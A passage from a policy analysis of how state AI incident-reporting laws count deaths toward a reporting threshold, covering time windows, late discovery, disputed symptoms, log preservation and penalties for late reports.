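The illustrative clause does not settle this, because it takes "single incident" from the state laws without defining it. It could add a sentence: "Deaths that result from the same fault form a single incident, wherever and whenever they occur, until someone corrects the fault." "Fault" would need a fairly narrow definition. If it included a model's general tendency to give bad advice, unrelated deaths around the world could count as one incident lasting for years. Releasing a new version that still has the fault should also not start a new incident.

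This addition makes the choice of starting date more important. If the window ran from the update and the deaths were spread evenly, a 30-day limit would include about 11 deaths and a one-year limit about 133. The clause avoids this by starting a separate window for each patient.

The state laws probably would not cover this case anyway, because an honest dosing error is not among the conduct they list. The case is still a useful test because a legislature could easily apply the same threshold to a wider range of AI systems.

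The table compares the results for a limit on the time between exposure and death. For the outbreak, the time runs from the release.

| Case and method of counting | 30 days | One year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 40, below | 58, above | 58, above |
| Radiation, every cancer | 25, below | 172, above | 8,082, above |
| Radiation, excess cancers only | 12, below | 12, below | 82, above |
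| Dosing error, each overdose separate | 1, below | 1, below | 1, below |
| Dosing error, one incident | 200, above | 200, above | 200, above |

(The radiation figures assume that all cancers are fatal, and they count each one when it appears. The 25 deaths within 30 days consist of the 12 early ones and about 13 ordinary cancers.)

The 30-day limit gives the wrong answer for the outbreak and, if all 70 extra cancers are fatal, for the release. A one-year limit is long enough for the outbreak. Removing the limit gives the right answer for the release only if officials count the excess cancers, and it doesn't change the answer for the dosing error.

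### Late discovery and disputed symptoms

A threshold gives a developer a reason to learn about deaths slowly. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company can put it off by not looking. The Illinois deadline is harder to delay. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that it runs from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company could not wait for its lawyers to reach a formal conclusion, but it could still avoid learning the facts. A legislature could close this gap by running the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have known them.

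The dosing error shows why developers should not be the only source of reports. Each hospital sees one death, often of someone who was already seriously ill, and may never suspect the software. The developer can see the pattern more easily but has less reason to look for it. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but the text in AGORA requires the state's emergency office to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's. A law could require a review whenever several hospitals report similar deaths involving the same system.

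Time limits can also encourage people to delay treatment or dispute when it began. For example, under Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) guidance for trucks and buses, an incident does not count as an accident if someone discovers an injury and gets treatment after leaving the scene, because the treatment was not immediate. A company would therefore have a cleaner record if injured people went home before getting treatment. An AI law that counted only injuries treated within a few days would create the same incentive.

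Counting to the first symptom keeps a death from being excluded because treatment prolonged the patient's life. But it gives people a reason to dispute early symptoms, as they did in Margaret Whitecotton's case. When the total stands at 50, one patient's cough could determine whether the next death counts. The developer might blame the cough on an earlier cold, while officials might look for evidence that the patient fell ill within the window. Doctors who record symptoms before anyone knows the total are less likely to be influenced by the threshold, so their notes should carry more weight than a reconstruction made years later.

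The estimate of excess deaths needs similar protection. Before it sees how many people have died, the panel should publish its method and the number of deaths it would expect without the incident. Otherwise, either side could press for a small change in the expected number to move the estimate across 50. The developer should be able to challenge the estimate but not choose the panel.

Logs raise a different problem, because the developer often controls them. The clause allows officials to reopen a classification for ten years, so once an incident comes to light, the developer should have to preserve the relevant logs for that long. The duty should cover only material connected with a reported incident, because keeping every user's conversations for ten years would seriously intrude on privacy.

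Outside checks may also help. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will require an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and, from 2028, annual independent audits of large developers. Auditors could examine whether a developer followed up on signs of harm and corrected its earlier reports. California makes those corrections optional, but a law with a provisional classification would have to require them.

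The penalty for late reporting should not apply to honest early reports. If a developer reported 40 deaths on day 30 of the outbreak and the total later reached 58, its report was still accurate when it was made. Penalizing that developer would give others a reason to wait until the count stopped rising before they reported. The penalty should apply to a developer that knew about the 51st death and did not report it.
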